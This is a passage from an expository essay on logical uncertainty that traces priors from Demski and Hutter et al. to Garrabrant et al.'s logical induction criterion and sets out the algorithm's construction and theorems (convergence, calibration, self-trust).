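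The next best thing is a program that gives each sentence a sequence of estimates $M_1(\varphi), M_2(\varphi), \dots$ that converge to a coherent $P(\varphi)$. Most of the work before 2016 was a search for a good $P$, called a *logical prior*.

### Random theories

*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) builds a theory at random. The process draws sentences one at a time, with short ones more likely, discards any that contradict the sentences kept so far, and never stops. $P(\varphi)$ is the chance that $\varphi$ ends up in the theory. A provable sentence can't contradict anything the process has kept, so it eventually enters the theory and gets probability 1.

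Since no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent, Demski uses an approximation. The program draws sentences, searches for contradictions for a time $t$, and backtracks if it finds one. When $\varphi$ or its negation appears, the program records which, raises $t$, and starts again. The proportion of runs that reach $\varphi$ converges to $P(\varphi)$.

Demski admits that the prior is bad at generalising. The reasoner's probability for a universal claim need not approach 1, however many instances it sees. An example is "no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic", which means that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic proves every instance (0 does not encode such a proof, 1 does not, and so on). But it can't refute "some number encodes such a proof", and the random process might draw that false sentence first, so the sentence always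 keeps some probability.

Christiano raised another problem at a MIRI workshop. Suppose a reasoner knows that exactly 90% of the numbers below $10^{100}$ have some property, and knows nothing else about the property. It should give "7 has the property" a probability of about 90%. Demski's process is quite likely to draw either that sentence or its negation early on, with roughly equal chances of each, so it assigns a probability nearer 50%. Jeremy Hahn, who wrote up the workshop, still thought Demski's proposal was "closest to satisfactory".

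### A better prior that no computer can approach

Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, started from a wish-list that included learning universal claims. They require that

$$P(\forall x\,\varphi(x))=\lim_{n\to\infty}P(\varphi(t_1)\land\dots\land\varphi(t_n)),$$

where $t_1,t_2,\dots$ run through everything the language can name. This stops a reasoner from believing in exceptions that nobody could ever point to. They also require $P$ to be positive for every sentence that is true in some model where, roughly, any exception has a name. After $n$ confirmed instances, the probability of the universal claim is

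$$\frac{P(\forall x\,\varphi(x))}{P(\varphi(t_1)\land\dots\land\varphi(t_n))}.$$

The denominator falls towards the numerator, which is positive, so the ratio goes to 1. To show that such a $P$ exists, Hutter and colleagues list all the sentences that have a suitable model, choose one model for each, and give the $i$th model the weight $1/(i(i+1))$, so that the weights add up to 1. But no algorithm can decide which sentences belong on the list.

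A cleverer construction can't fix this. MIRI's *New report* (December 2014) presented a theorem that Will Sawin and Demski had proved at a workshop in July 2013. Under modest coherence conditions, any computable sequence of probability estimates that learns every true universal claim eventually assigns very low probabilities to some true sentences of the form "for every $x$ there is a $y$".

A sentence about the reasoner's own estimates shows how this can happen. Let $S$ be equivalent to "for every $k$, there is a stage $n$ after $k$ at which $M_n(S)<1/k$". Suppose $S$ is false. Then for some $k$, the estimate of $S$ stays at or above $1/k$ at every stage after $k$. This is a true universal claim, so the reasoner learns it, and since it contradicts $S$, the estimate of $S$ must go to 0. That is impossible if the estimate stays at or above $1/k$, so $S$ is true. Its estimates therefore get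 arbitrarily close to 0 at arbitrarily late stages. Since they also converge, their limit is 0, and the reasoner has ruled out a true sentence.

Hutter and colleagues' prior learns every universal claim and never rules out a true sentence, so no program can approximate it. Because a program can approximate Demski's prior, and that prior gives every consistent sentence a positive probability, it had to fail at learning universal claims. Someone checking priors against a list of desired properties would probably have treated these as two separate defects to repair.

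### Weaker consistency and self-reference

Christiano's proposal, summarised in MIRI's *New report* (June 2014), is a tractable algorithm that relaxes logical consistency to suit a reasoner with limited time. The algorithm's probabilities need not satisfy $P(A)\le P(B)$ until it has proved that $A$ implies $B$. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof is found, which is when they are most useful.

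Another line of work concerned what a reasoner can believe about its own probabilities. Alfred Tarski had proved that a consistent theory of arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then construct a version of "this sentence is false". Christiano proposed using probabilities instead of truth, and letting the reasoner know its own probabilities to any accuracy short of perfect. If $a<P(\varphi)<b$, then the reasoner is certain that $a<P(\varphi)<b$. Take a sentence $G$ that is equivalent to "$P(G)<0.5$". If $P(G)$ were below 0.5, the reasoner would be certain of that, and so certain of $G$, which would make $P(G)$ equal to 1. If $P(G)$ were above 0.5, the reasoner would be certain that $G$ is false, which would make $P(G)$ equal to 0. So $P(G)$ must be exactly 0.5. The rule then doesn't let the reasoner know whether $P(G)$ is below 0.5, so no contradiction follows.

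At a week-long MIRI workshop, Christiano and three others turned this into a proof that a coherent assignment of this kind exists. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem and, as *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges, gives no way to compute the assignment. The reasoner also remains logically omniscient about everything except itself.

### Two half-solutions

An approximation that converges to a perfect prior may still give useless estimates along the way. It could assign any probability to "this program outputs 0" until it has run the program, then switch to 0 or 1. In 2015 and 2016, Garrabrant and various co-authors therefore began to put conditions on the estimates themselves.

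*Inductive Coherence* deals with logical patterns. Suppose a program can quickly write out three sentences for each $n$, of which exactly one is provably true. They might be "$f(n)=0$", "$f(n)=1$" and "neither", for some very slow computation $f$. Garrabrant and colleagues require that

$$M_n(\varphi_n)+M_n(\psi_n)+M_n(\chi_n)\to 1,$$

even if nobody could run $f(n)$ by stage $n$. They meet the condition by changing Demski's prior so that it draws random programs instead of random sentences, and accepts or rejects everything a program prints as a block. A program that prints only theorems has some fixed length, so after enough draws the process almost certainly picks it. It then accepts the whole list, including theorems whose proofs it has had no time to find.

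Nothing in the method leads it to give "the $10^{100}$th digit of π is a 7" a probability of 10%. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) deals with frequencies like that. It considers a power of 3 so large that writing it as a tower of exponents takes more than seven trillion 3s. Nobody is likely ever to learn its first digit, but about 30.1% of the powers of 3 (exactly $\log_{10}2$) begin with a 1, so that is the reasonable probability that this one does. The paper's algorithm searches for a simple class of sentences that includes the one in question, and checks how often the members it has managed to decide are true. It also checks whether any short program can pick out a subset with a noticeably different frequency. If none can, it uses the frequency of the class as the probability. The algorithm is not designed to obey the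 laws of probability in the long run.

MIRI's 2016 post *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, which covers *Inductive Coherence* and a companion paper about frequencies, reports that the methods for one problem did not seem to help with the other. It adds that researchers, without probability theory to guide them, were "reduced to using intuition" to list desirable properties, and then found out which were possible. *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score* proposes a prior that does as well as possible against an adversary who chooses the truth values, but ranks it below Demski's original prior.

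### One condition instead of a list

The solution came from an old argument about gambling, which treats $P(\varphi)$ as the price at which a reasoner will buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if $\varphi$ is true. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had argued that these prices should obey the laws of probability, because otherwise a bookie can arrange a "Dutch book", a set of bets on which the reasoner loses whatever happens. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that this standard is too demanding. If a reasoner sells tickets on a digit of π for 10 cents, a bookie who has computed the digit can profit without risk, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe.

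Ian Hacking, in 1967, and later Eells wanted a weaker version. *Logical Induction* supplies one by requiring only that no efficiently computable betting strategy makes unlimited profit at limited risk.

The betting criterion covers both half-solutions because a bettor can profit from either sort of mistake. If a reasoner prices two incompatible claims at 70 and 60 cents, a bettor can sell it one ticket on each for a total of $1.30 and pay out at most $1. If it prices a series of claims at 20 cents each when only one in ten is true, with no pattern to which ones, a bettor who keeps selling it tickets makes about 10 cents a ticket. A reasoner that kept making either mistake forever would lose money without limit to a simple program.

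Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people had wanted from a logically uncertain reasoner, some of them decades old. They designed their algorithm to have two of these and proved that formal versions of ten more follow.

| Property | What it asks of the reasoner | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Computable approximability | A program can calculate and refine the probabilities | Designed in |
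| Approximate inexploitability | Nobody can run a Dutch book against it in practice | Designed in |
| Coherence in the limit | Its beliefs become consistent given unlimited time | Follows |
| Approximate coherence | It respects logical relations before it has proofs | Follows |
| Statistical patterns | It gives 10% to an unknown digit being a 7 | Follows |
| Calibration | About 30% of the claims it gives 30% are true | Follows |
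| Non-dogmatism | It is never permanently certain without proof | Follows |
| Uniform non-dogmatism | It gives some probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list | Follows |
| Universal inductivity | It does as well as Solomonoff's method, given enough time | Follows |
| Approximate Bayesianism | Its conditional probabilities roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Follows |
| Introspection | It knows what it knows | Follows |
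| Self-trust | It expects its later beliefs to be more accurate | Follows |
| Gaifman inductivity | It becomes sure of a universal claim as it sees more instances | Impossible with the others |
| Efficiency | It runs fast enough to use | Not met |
| Decision rationality | It spends its effort on claims that matter to a decision | Not met |
| Counterpossible questions | It can say what would follow if a theorem were false | Unclear |
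| Old evidence | It credits a new theory for explaining facts already known | Unclear |

Many of the properties that follow from the betting criterion are weak because they hold only in the limit, or with errors that may take an extremely long time to shrink.

### A new aim or a new technique?

The change was mostly in technique. The Benford paper and *Logical Induction* both offer an ideal standard. The Benford paper says its goal was to illustrate a desirable property of reasoning, rather than to provide an algorithm for a general AI to use directly. *Logical Induction* says its criterion captures "a portion of what it means to do good reasoning", and calls its own algorithm impractical. Garrabrant and colleagues clearly gave up only one aim, certainty about universal claims, and they did so because Sawin and Demski had proved that they had to.

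The goal in the 2014 agenda was to find satisfactory priors that a reasoner with limited time could approximate. The new criterion doesn't pick out a prior, and reasoners with very different opinions can meet it, because it constrains how beliefs develop over time, not where they start. This change in what counted as an answer had begun with the earlier partial solutions, which already put conditions on a reasoner's intermediate estimates.

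Intuition still played a part. Inexploitability was itself on the list, and much of the case for building on it is that it leads to so many of the others. Garrabrant and colleagues presumably knew what their criterion could do when they drew up the list, so meeting ten of the seventeen items is less impressive than it would be if the list had been fixed in advance. It still counts for something, because philosophers and mathematicians who had never heard of the criterion had asked for most of those ten.

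Some researchers kept looking for priors. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* had described how a "troll" who chooses which theorems to prove next can manipulate reasoners that update on proofs as they arrive, pushing their probability for an undecided sentence up and down indefinitely. *An Untrollable Mathematician* later constructed a prior that prevents this. Much like Demski's, it draws sentences at random. Until a sentence is settled, the prior always has some chance of drawing it next and some chance of drawing its negation, so the troll can't push the sentence's probability all the way to 0 or 1.

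## What does the logical induction criterion require, and how can it be met?

The rule that no efficient bettor should make unlimited profit at limited risk leaves open how to measure profit. Arithmetic can neither prove nor refute some sentences, so a ticket on a mathematical sentence may never pay out, and it is then unclear whether the bettor has won anything. Garrabrant and colleagues needed a way to value every ticket on every day, whether or not its sentence has been proved or refuted, and most of their definitions serve that purpose.

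### Prices, theorems and plausible worlds

A reasoner works in a fixed formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, over days numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. On day $n$ it writes down a *belief state* $P_n$, a finite list of sentences with a rational number from 0 to 1 beside each. Sentences not on the list get 0. Each number is both a probability and a price. If $P_n(\varphi)=0.75$, anyone can buy or sell shares in $\varphi$ on day $n$ at 75 cents, and a share is worth one dollar if $\varphi$ is true and nothing if it is false. A computable sequence of belief states is called a *market*.

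The reasoner has to write out its beliefs because the theory must distinguish what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out. For example, most people know that "1 + 1 is even" is true, but they have to count if the same sentence has several dozen ones.

The *deductive process* is a growing list of proved sentences, $D_1\subseteq D_2\subseteq D_3\subseteq\dots$, and each stage is finite and computable. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most $n$ characters.

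A *world* assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is *plausible* on day $n$ if it makes everything in $D_n$ true and handles "and", "or" and "not" correctly. It need not be consistent with arithmetic as a whole. If the shortest proof that a certain digit of π is a 7 has a million characters, worlds in which the digit is a 3 can stay plausible until the millionth day. This is how the theory represents ignorance of logical facts. It also lets a program check plausibility for any finite set of sentences by using truth tables.

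### Traders and exploitation

A *trader* is a program that takes the day number $n$ and outputs a strategy, which is a finite list of sentences, each with a formula for how many shares to buy. A negative number means selling. The formula may use all the prices up to and including today's, combined by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and a form of division that keeps the divisor away from zero. These formulas are all continuous, so a tiny change in price never causes a jump in the trade.

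The trader is *efficiently computable* if it can write out its strategy in at most some polynomial number of steps in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $10n^3+3$. The polynomial bound is mostly a convenience. Restricting the traders to linear time would give a less demanding criterion, which the same construction would meet.

A trader can make money using very little information. One of the paper's examples compares the price of $\varphi$ with that of "not not $\varphi$", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one in an amount equal to the difference in price. If the prices are 40 and 50 cents, it buys a tenth of a share for 4 cents and sells a tenth for 5. The shares cancel out in every plausible world and the trader keeps a cent, although nothing in the program depends on what $\varphi$ means. Solomonoff induction requires each program to predict all the data, whereas a trader can contribute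 one small correction and ignore everything else.

Let $T_i[\varphi]$ be the number of shares of $\varphi$ that a trader buys on day $i$. In a world $W$, counting truth as 1 and falsity as 0, its net worth after day $n$ is

$$\sum_{i\le n}\sum_{\varphi}T_i[\varphi]\,\bigl(W(\varphi)-P_i(\varphi)\bigr).$$

The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over every day $n$ and every world that is plausible on that day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market meets the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a *logical inductor*. The main theorem of *Logical Induction* is that for every deductive process, some computable sequence of belief states meets the criterion.

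Because shares are valued in plausible worlds, they can count toward a trader's gains even if they never pay out. Suppose arithmetic proves "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" but can't decide either one. A trader buys ten shares of $\varphi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents, for $5 altogether. Once "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" is on the list of proved sentences, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. A trader could therefore exploit a market that kept offering those prices.

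### Thirty cents a day

Suppose that a new sentence appears each day at a price of 0.30, and that its proof arrives the next day. A trader buys one share of each. After its purchase on day $n$ it holds $n$ shares, and $n-1$ of them have proofs, so each of those has gained 0.70 in every plausible world. The newest share could still be worth $1 or nothing. The trader's net worth is therefore

$$0.70(n-1)-0.30\ \text{ at worst, and }\ 0.70\,n\ \text{ at best.}$$

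Its lowest value is −0.30, on the first day, and it has no upper bound. The trader therefore exploits these prices, so no logical inductor can have them.

At a price of 0.99, the trader would still gain a cent a day. Even prices that climb towards 1 can be too low. If the price on day $n$ is $1-1/n$, the trader's gains are $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\dots$, which grows without limit. If it is $1-1/n^2$, the gains never exceed about $1.64$, so this trader doesn't exploit the market. When proofs arrive the next day, the criterion therefore requires the amounts by which prices fall short of 1 to have a finite sum, which is a stronger condition than prices tending to 1.

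Suppose instead that proofs are slower, and the proof of the $n$th sentence takes another $2^n$ days. A trader that bought a share every day would accumulate shares in unproved sentences, and its worst-case loss would have no limit. A trader can avoid this by waiting for each proof before buying another share. It then never risks more than 0.30 and gains 0.70 infinitely often, so prices of 0.30 still break the criterion. But it makes its first four purchases on days 1, 3, 11 and 2,059, and then has to wait $2^{2059}$ days before the fifth. Garrabrant and colleagues chose traders like this to keep their own proofs simple, and they point out that cleverer ones would profit sooner. The criterion itself, however, only concerns what happens over an infinite future.

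### How the algorithm finds its prices

To meet the criterion, a reasoner must avoid being exploited by any of infinitely many traders, all of which can respond to the day's prices. The *logical induction algorithm* does this by simulating the traders and choosing prices at which they have nothing to gain.

The logical induction algorithm begins by listing the efficient traders. No program can determine in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial and uses the polynomial as a time limit. A program that hasn't produced a valid strategy when its time is up makes no trade that day. The resulting list contains every efficient trader and nothing else.

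The algorithm then caps each trader's losses. Let the cap be $b$ dollars. In a given plausible world, let $w$ be the trader's worth so far and $L$ the amount that today's trade would lose. The algorithm multiplies the trade by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of

$$\frac{1}{\max\bigl(1,\ L/(b+w)\bigr)}.$$

Suppose the cap is $1, the trader is already down 60 cents in some plausible world, and today's trade would lose another 80 cents there. Only 40 cents remain, so the algorithm halves the trade (or cuts it further, if some other world requires it). A trader that has already lost the full amount of the cap in some plausible world makes no more trades. The cap doesn't affect a trader whose losses would always have stayed below it. Any trader that exploits the market has some limit to its losses, so it still exploits the market if the cap is high enough.

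Nobody knows in advance which cap a trader needs, so the algorithm uses all of them. It combines every trader $k$, under every cap $b$, into a single *trading firm*:

$$F_n=\sum_{k}\sum_{b}2^{-k-b}\,\bigl(\text{trader }k\text{ with cap }b\bigr)_n.$$

Trader $k$ joins on day $k$, so only finitely many are active at once. The sum over caps has infinitely many terms, but above some value the cap can't yet have had any effect, so a program can add up all the remaining copies in one step. The firm can never lose more than $\sum_k 2^{-k}\sum_b b\,2^{-b}=2$ dollars. If any trader on the list exploits the market, so does the firm. For example, if the exploiter is trader 10 and needs a cap of $3, the firm gets 1/8,192 of that trader's profits, which is still an unlimited amount, and the other traders can cost the firm at most $2.

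This leaves one opponent instead of infinitely many, and the algorithm has to find prices at which the firm can't win. The difficulty is that the firm's trades depend on the prices. Take a trial set of prices $V$, see how many shares $F(V)[\varphi]$ of each sentence the firm would buy, and adjust every price by the rule

$$V(\varphi)\ \longmapsto\ \min\bigl(1,\max\bigl(0,\ V(\varphi)+F(V)[\varphi]\bigr)\bigr).$$

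Adding a number of shares to a price makes no economic sense, but it raises the price if the firm is buying and lowers it if the firm is selling. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous map from a cube to itself, in any finite number of dimensions, leaves at least one point unmoved. So there are prices that this rule doesn't change. At those prices, every sentence the firm buys must cost $1 and every sentence it sells must cost $0, so the firm can't gain from either trade, whatever turns out to be true.

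For a single sentence with price $p$, suppose the firm wants to buy $0.6-p$ shares. The fixed point is 0.60, where it buys none. If the firm instead wants $1.5-p$ shares, the price goes to 1 and the firm pays 50 cents for half a share, which is worth at most 50 cents.

Brouwer's theorem is also why trades must be continuous. Let $\chi$ be a sentence equivalent to "the price of $\chi$ today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought one share of $\chi$ below 50 cents and sold one share at 50 or above would trade at every price. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must have a price in between at which it does neither.

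The fixed point may involve irrational prices, which a program can't write down, so the algorithm tries every list of rational prices in turn until it finds one at which the firm gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in every world. Continuity guarantees that such a list exists close to the fixed point. Checking a candidate takes finite time, because only the truth values of the sentences the firm trades in matter. The list it finds becomes the day's belief state, and the next day the algorithm repeats the process with one more trader in the firm. Over all time the firm gains at most $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots=1$ dollar. It therefore doesn't exploit the market, which means that no efficient trader does either.

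The step that sets prices does not use theorems. It prevents gains in all worlds, including absurd ones. The deductive process affects prices only through the caps on traders' losses. When a sentence is proved, the worlds in which it is false stop being plausible. Traders who bought the sentence can then lose more before they reach their caps, and traders who sold it can lose less. This shifts the firm's demand towards the traders who were right, and prices move accordingly.

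Every step is a finite computation, so the algorithm is computable, but it is far too slow to use in practice. With only ten sentences and prices in whole cents, it would have to search about $10^{20}$ belief states and check each against 1,024 assignments of truth values. In an actual run, the trading firm would soon trade in far more than ten sentences and need much finer prices. The running time also depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices, so the paper doesn't give a specific one.

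It is also hard to see why a given price moved. In an abridged version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) admit that how their inductor updates its beliefs "is not very transparent". MIRI wanted machines people could understand, so it would presumably count this as a drawback, even in a theoretical model.

### What the prices settle to

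The theorems in this section and the next two hold for every logical inductor, not only the one that the algorithm produces. Each proof assumes that the prices go wrong in some lasting way that an efficient program can detect, then constructs an efficient trader that exploits the error. Since no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, the assumption must be false.

*Convergence* is the simplest case. The price of every sentence tends to a limit, $P_\infty(\varphi)$. If it didn't, the price would fall below some level, say 0.40, and rise above a higher one, say 0.60, infinitely often. A trader could buy a share below 0.40, sell it above 0.60, and make at least 20 cents each time. The trader must never hold more than one share. If it bought ten shares, then a hundred, then a thousand, every round would be profitable, but its possible losses would have no limit, so it wouldn't count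 as exploiting the market.

The limiting prices are also *coherent* in Gaifman's sense. Suppose two sentences can't both be true, but their limiting prices add up to 5 cents more than the limiting price of "one or the other". A trader could wait until the prices had almost settled and the sentences had been proved incompatible, then each day sell a share of each sentence and buy a share of "one or the other". The payouts would cancel in every plausible world, so the trader would make about 5 cents a day.

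If a sentence can be neither proved nor disproved in arithmetic, its price converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price instead fell towards 0. A trader could spend 50 cents on shares when the price dropped below 50 cents, another 25 cents when it dropped below 25 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total, but the number of shares it held would grow without limit. Because the sentence can't be disproved, there would always be a plausible world in which every share was worth $1.

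How close the limit can get to 0 depends on how complicated the sentence is. If $\kappa(\varphi)$ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $\varphi$, and arithmetic can't refute $\varphi$, then

$$P_\infty(\varphi)\ge C\cdot 2^{-\kappa(\varphi)}$$

for some positive constant $C$ that is the same for all sentences. This is the same kind of preference for simplicity as in Solomonoff's weights. If the language has extra symbols that the axioms don't mention, they can stand for observations, and the limiting prices then predict a sequence of bits at least as well as Solomonoff's method, up to a constant factor.

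### Getting ahead of the proofs

Beliefs can be coherent in the limit even if the estimates along the way are useless, so a logical inductor's more interesting beliefs are those it holds before it has proofs.

*Provability induction* concerns a sequence of theorems $\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\dots$ that an efficient program can write down, however hard they are to prove. The theorem is that

$$P_n(\varphi_n)\to 1.$$

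The proof is based on the patient thirty-cent trader. If the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ kept falling below $1-\varepsilon$, that trader could buy one share at a time and gain at least $\varepsilon$ infinitely often. The trader must also detect when a proof has arrived without exceeding its daily time limit, so it limits the number of steps it spends checking. This can delay detection, but it never makes the trader treat a sentence as proved when it hasn't been.

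For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but arithmetic can't prove this in general. For any particular input, running the program proves it. The inductor comes to believe "the output on input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" by day $n$, even if the run takes until day $2^n$ or much longer. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who, after checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas, could reasonably trust the next one before he had a proof.

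Let $f$ be any computable function, however fast it grows. On day $n$, the inductor assigns a probability to the claim that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction in $f(n)$ or fewer symbols, and this probability approaches 1 as $n$ increases. But its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent stays below 1 for ever, because the axioms neither prove nor disprove their own consistency.

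The inductor also learns relations between sentences before it can determine which of them are true. If exactly three out of every seven sentences in some pattern are true, the sum of the seven prices approaches 3. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling one share of each and waiting for the proofs.

The paper's theorem on *calibration* applies to sentences that arithmetic can decide. Suppose, for example, that the price of $\varphi_n$ is between 0.79 and 0.81 on infinitely many days. If the proportion of true sentences on those days converges, its limit is roughly within that range. If the limit were 0.90, a trader could buy whenever the price was in the range and make an average of about 9 cents a share.

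The condition that the proportion settles down is a real restriction, because some sequences never meet it. Imagine sentences that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the sentences in each block are either all true or all false, depending on an unpredictable digit of π. The sensible price for each sentence is 50 cents. But after four blocks, 1,000 of the 1,111 sentences belong to the last one, so the proportion that are true is either above 90% or below 10%. If the digits keep varying, the proportion will keep swinging between these extremes. A reasoner with the right probabilities will therefore look badly calibrated most of the time, and the theorem guarantees only that the proportion returns close to those probabilities infinitely often.

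A related theorem concerns *learned frequencies*. Suppose that a proportion $p$ of the sentences in a sequence are true, and that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite subsequence with a different proportion. Then $P_n(\varphi_n)\to p$. If the price kept dropping to $p-\varepsilon$, a trader could buy at those moments. By assumption, a proportion $p$ of the sentences it bought would be true, so it would gain about $\varepsilon$ a share on average.

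The standard example is that an unknown digit of π has a 10% chance of being a 7, but the digit has to be a very distant one. A program can calculate the $n$th digit in a number of steps polynomial in $n$, so a trader can work it out on day $n$, and the price has to move towards 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use the digit at position $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$, where Ack is the Ackermann function. It grows so fast that nobody could write out its value for $n=4$ in ordinary digits. For these digits the price tends to 10%, on the unproved but plausible assumption that they can't be predicted efficiently.

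### Beliefs about its own beliefs

A program computes an inductor's prices, and arithmetic can describe programs, so some of the sentences traded in the market are about the market itself.

The inductor's probability for the claim that today's price of $\varphi_n$ lies between $a_n$ and $b_n$ tends to 1 on days when the claim is true and to 0 on days when it is false, except when the price is extremely close to $a_n$ or $b_n$. This happens because traders can see today's prices. If the claim is true and its price is low, they can buy it, and a proof will eventually follow, since proving it only requires running the inductor's program up to day $n$. The exception arises because trades must be continuous, so no trader can react sharply at an exact threshold.

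The same exception deals with liar-like sentences. For any rational $p$ between 0 and 1, there are sentences $\chi_n$ for which arithmetic proves

$$\chi_n\ \leftrightarrow\ P_n(\chi_n)<p.$$

The theorem is that $P_n(\chi_n)\to p$. Suppose $p=0.80$. If the price were 0.75, the sentence would be true and a buyer would make 25 cents. If it were 0.85, the sentence would be false and a seller would keep 85 cents. The price is stable only when it is so close to 0.80 that no trader can tell which side it is on. For $p=0.5$, Christiano's self-referential probabilities had already given this answer, but there was no way to compute them.

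To state what an inductor believes about its future prices, Garrabrant and colleagues need a way of pricing quantities as well as sentences. For a quantity $X$ between 0 and 1, they take a bundle containing $1/k$ of a share in each of the $k$ claims "$X>0$", "$X>1/k$", "$X>2/k$" and so on. The bundle is worth about $X$ dollars, so its price on day $n$ (with $k=n$) is the inductor's expectation $E_n(X)$. If $f(n)$ is a later day, such as $2n$ or $2^n$, then

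$$P_n(\varphi_n)-E_n\bigl(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\bigr)\to 0.$$

Today's price comes to match the average of the possible later prices, weighted by the inductor's current probabilities. A price of 0.90 is consistent with a probable rise to 1, as long as a one-in-ten chance of a fall to 0 balances it. A trader could profit from a lasting gap between the price and the average. Suppose a share of $\varphi_n$ costs 0.40 today, and a bundle that pays the share's price on day $f(n)$ costs 0.60. A trader can sell the bundle, buy the share, and have 0.20 left over. On day $f(n)$ it sells the share for exactly what it owes on the bundle, so it keeps the 0.20 whatever the later price is.

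*Logical Induction* also proves a form of *self-trust*. If a logical inductor is asked for the probability of a sentence on the assumption that it will later consider the sentence more than 95% likely, its answer tends to at least 95%, even if its present probability is low. The proof uses the same kind of trade, but only in cases where the later price is high. Because of liar-like sentences, the theorem again needs careful wording, and it uses a gradual threshold instead of an exact one. For example, if $\varphi$ is equivalent to "my price on day $f(n)$ will be below 0.5", then $\varphi$ is false on the assumption that the later price is exactly 0.5, and the inductor should give it a probability near 0. If the assumption is only that the later price is very close to 0.5, the answer is about 0.5.

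This bears on the agenda's question about trusting a smarter successor, because the inductor on day $f(n)$ has computed for longer than the inductor on day $n$, which can't run the later calculations. The inductor can trust its later beliefs without proving them correct, so it avoids the obstacle that Löb's theorem poses for a proof-based reasoner. But the self-trust theorem concerns one program's beliefs, and a machine that rewrites itself would also need to trust what the new version does.

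### Changing finitely many days

Changing a market's prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it meets the criterion, a property called *closure under finite perturbations*. For example, a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices on day 23 are replaced with zeros, even though it then gives "1 + 1 = 2" no chance of being true on that day.

This is because any trader that exploits the altered market can be copied and adjusted to exploit the original one. The copy has the altered prices for those few days written into it, so it makes the same trades when it faces the original market. The two traders pay different prices only on the altered days, so their net worths never differ by more than a fixed amount. Since the first trader's net worth has a lower limit and no upper limit, the same is true of the copy's.

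It follows that any finite series of belief states, however foolish, is the beginning of some logical inductor and also of some market that isn't one. Even a billion days of a reasoner's predictions, whether excellent or nonsensical, can't show whether it meets the criterion.

The property isn't purely a weakness. A Bayesian reasoner that once gives a sentence probability 0 can never recover by updating on evidence, but a logical inductor that does so on day 23 can give it 0.9 on day 24. Garrabrant and colleagues also use the property to prove that a logical inductor remains one after *conditioning*, which means replacing $P_n(\varphi)$ with

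$$P_n(\varphi\mid\psi)=\frac{P_n(\varphi\land\psi)}{P_n(\psi)},$$

so long as $\psi$ is consistent with the axioms. The new prices meet the criterion for a deductive process that includes $\psi$. Early on, the ratio may be absurd. If the inductor hasn't yet learned how "and" works for these sentences, it might price "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" at 0.12 and $\psi$ at 0.01, which would make the conditional probability 1,200%. The definition caps it at 100%. The price of $\psi$ can be close to zero on only finitely many days, and the proof can ignore them.

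### Rates, finite times and action

Garrabrant and colleagues say an inductor learns a pattern "in a timely manner" if $P_n(\varphi_n)$ tends to the right value. This means that for any margin of error, there is some day after which the price on day $n$ is always within that margin. "Timely" is a generous word for this, because that day could come after any number of years.

No better formulation could give a computable deadline for convergence that covers every sentence. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin $\varepsilon$, a day after which the price is sure to stay above $1-\varepsilon$ if the sentence is a theorem. Then we could decide whether any sentence is provable by running two searches at once. The first is for a proof, and the second is for a margin $\varepsilon$ and a day after its deadline when the price is $1-\varepsilon$ or lower. If the sentence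 is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide in general what arithmetic proves, so no logical inductor has such a deadline. Faster convergence is still possible for particular kinds of sentence, and the paper leaves the trade-off between convergence speed and running time as an open problem.

Counting in days also leaves out how much computation each day takes. If an inductor assigns high probability to a sentence on day $n$ and the proof arrives on day $2^n$, the algorithm may still have spent more computing time on day $n$ than the proof would have taken. But with a fixed deductive process, the algorithm's running time on day $n$ is a fixed function of $n$, and provability induction holds however quickly the proofs grow. So for sequences of provable sentences whose proofs grow fast enough,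 the inductor assigns high probability to each sentence with less computation than proving it would take, at least from some unknown day onwards.

A logical inductor also only revises prices. It has no goals, takes no actions, and doesn't select which questions to work on. There is no obvious way to focus the algorithm on Goldbach's conjecture, for example, because it works through its list of traders in the same order whatever question is of interest. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate program might use an inductor when allocating its computing time, but they call this speculative.

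An agent built around an inductor would again face the agenda's problem of working out what would happen if a deterministic program took an action that it won't take. Until the deductive process rules the action out, the inductor gives it some probability, and the conditional probabilities of its consequences may well be sensible. Once the deductive process proves that the program won't take the action, the action's probability tends to 0. Calculating the conditional probabilities then means dividing by a number that approaches 0, and none of the theorems guarantees that the results are reasonable.

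## Is logical induction a standard, a design or a description?

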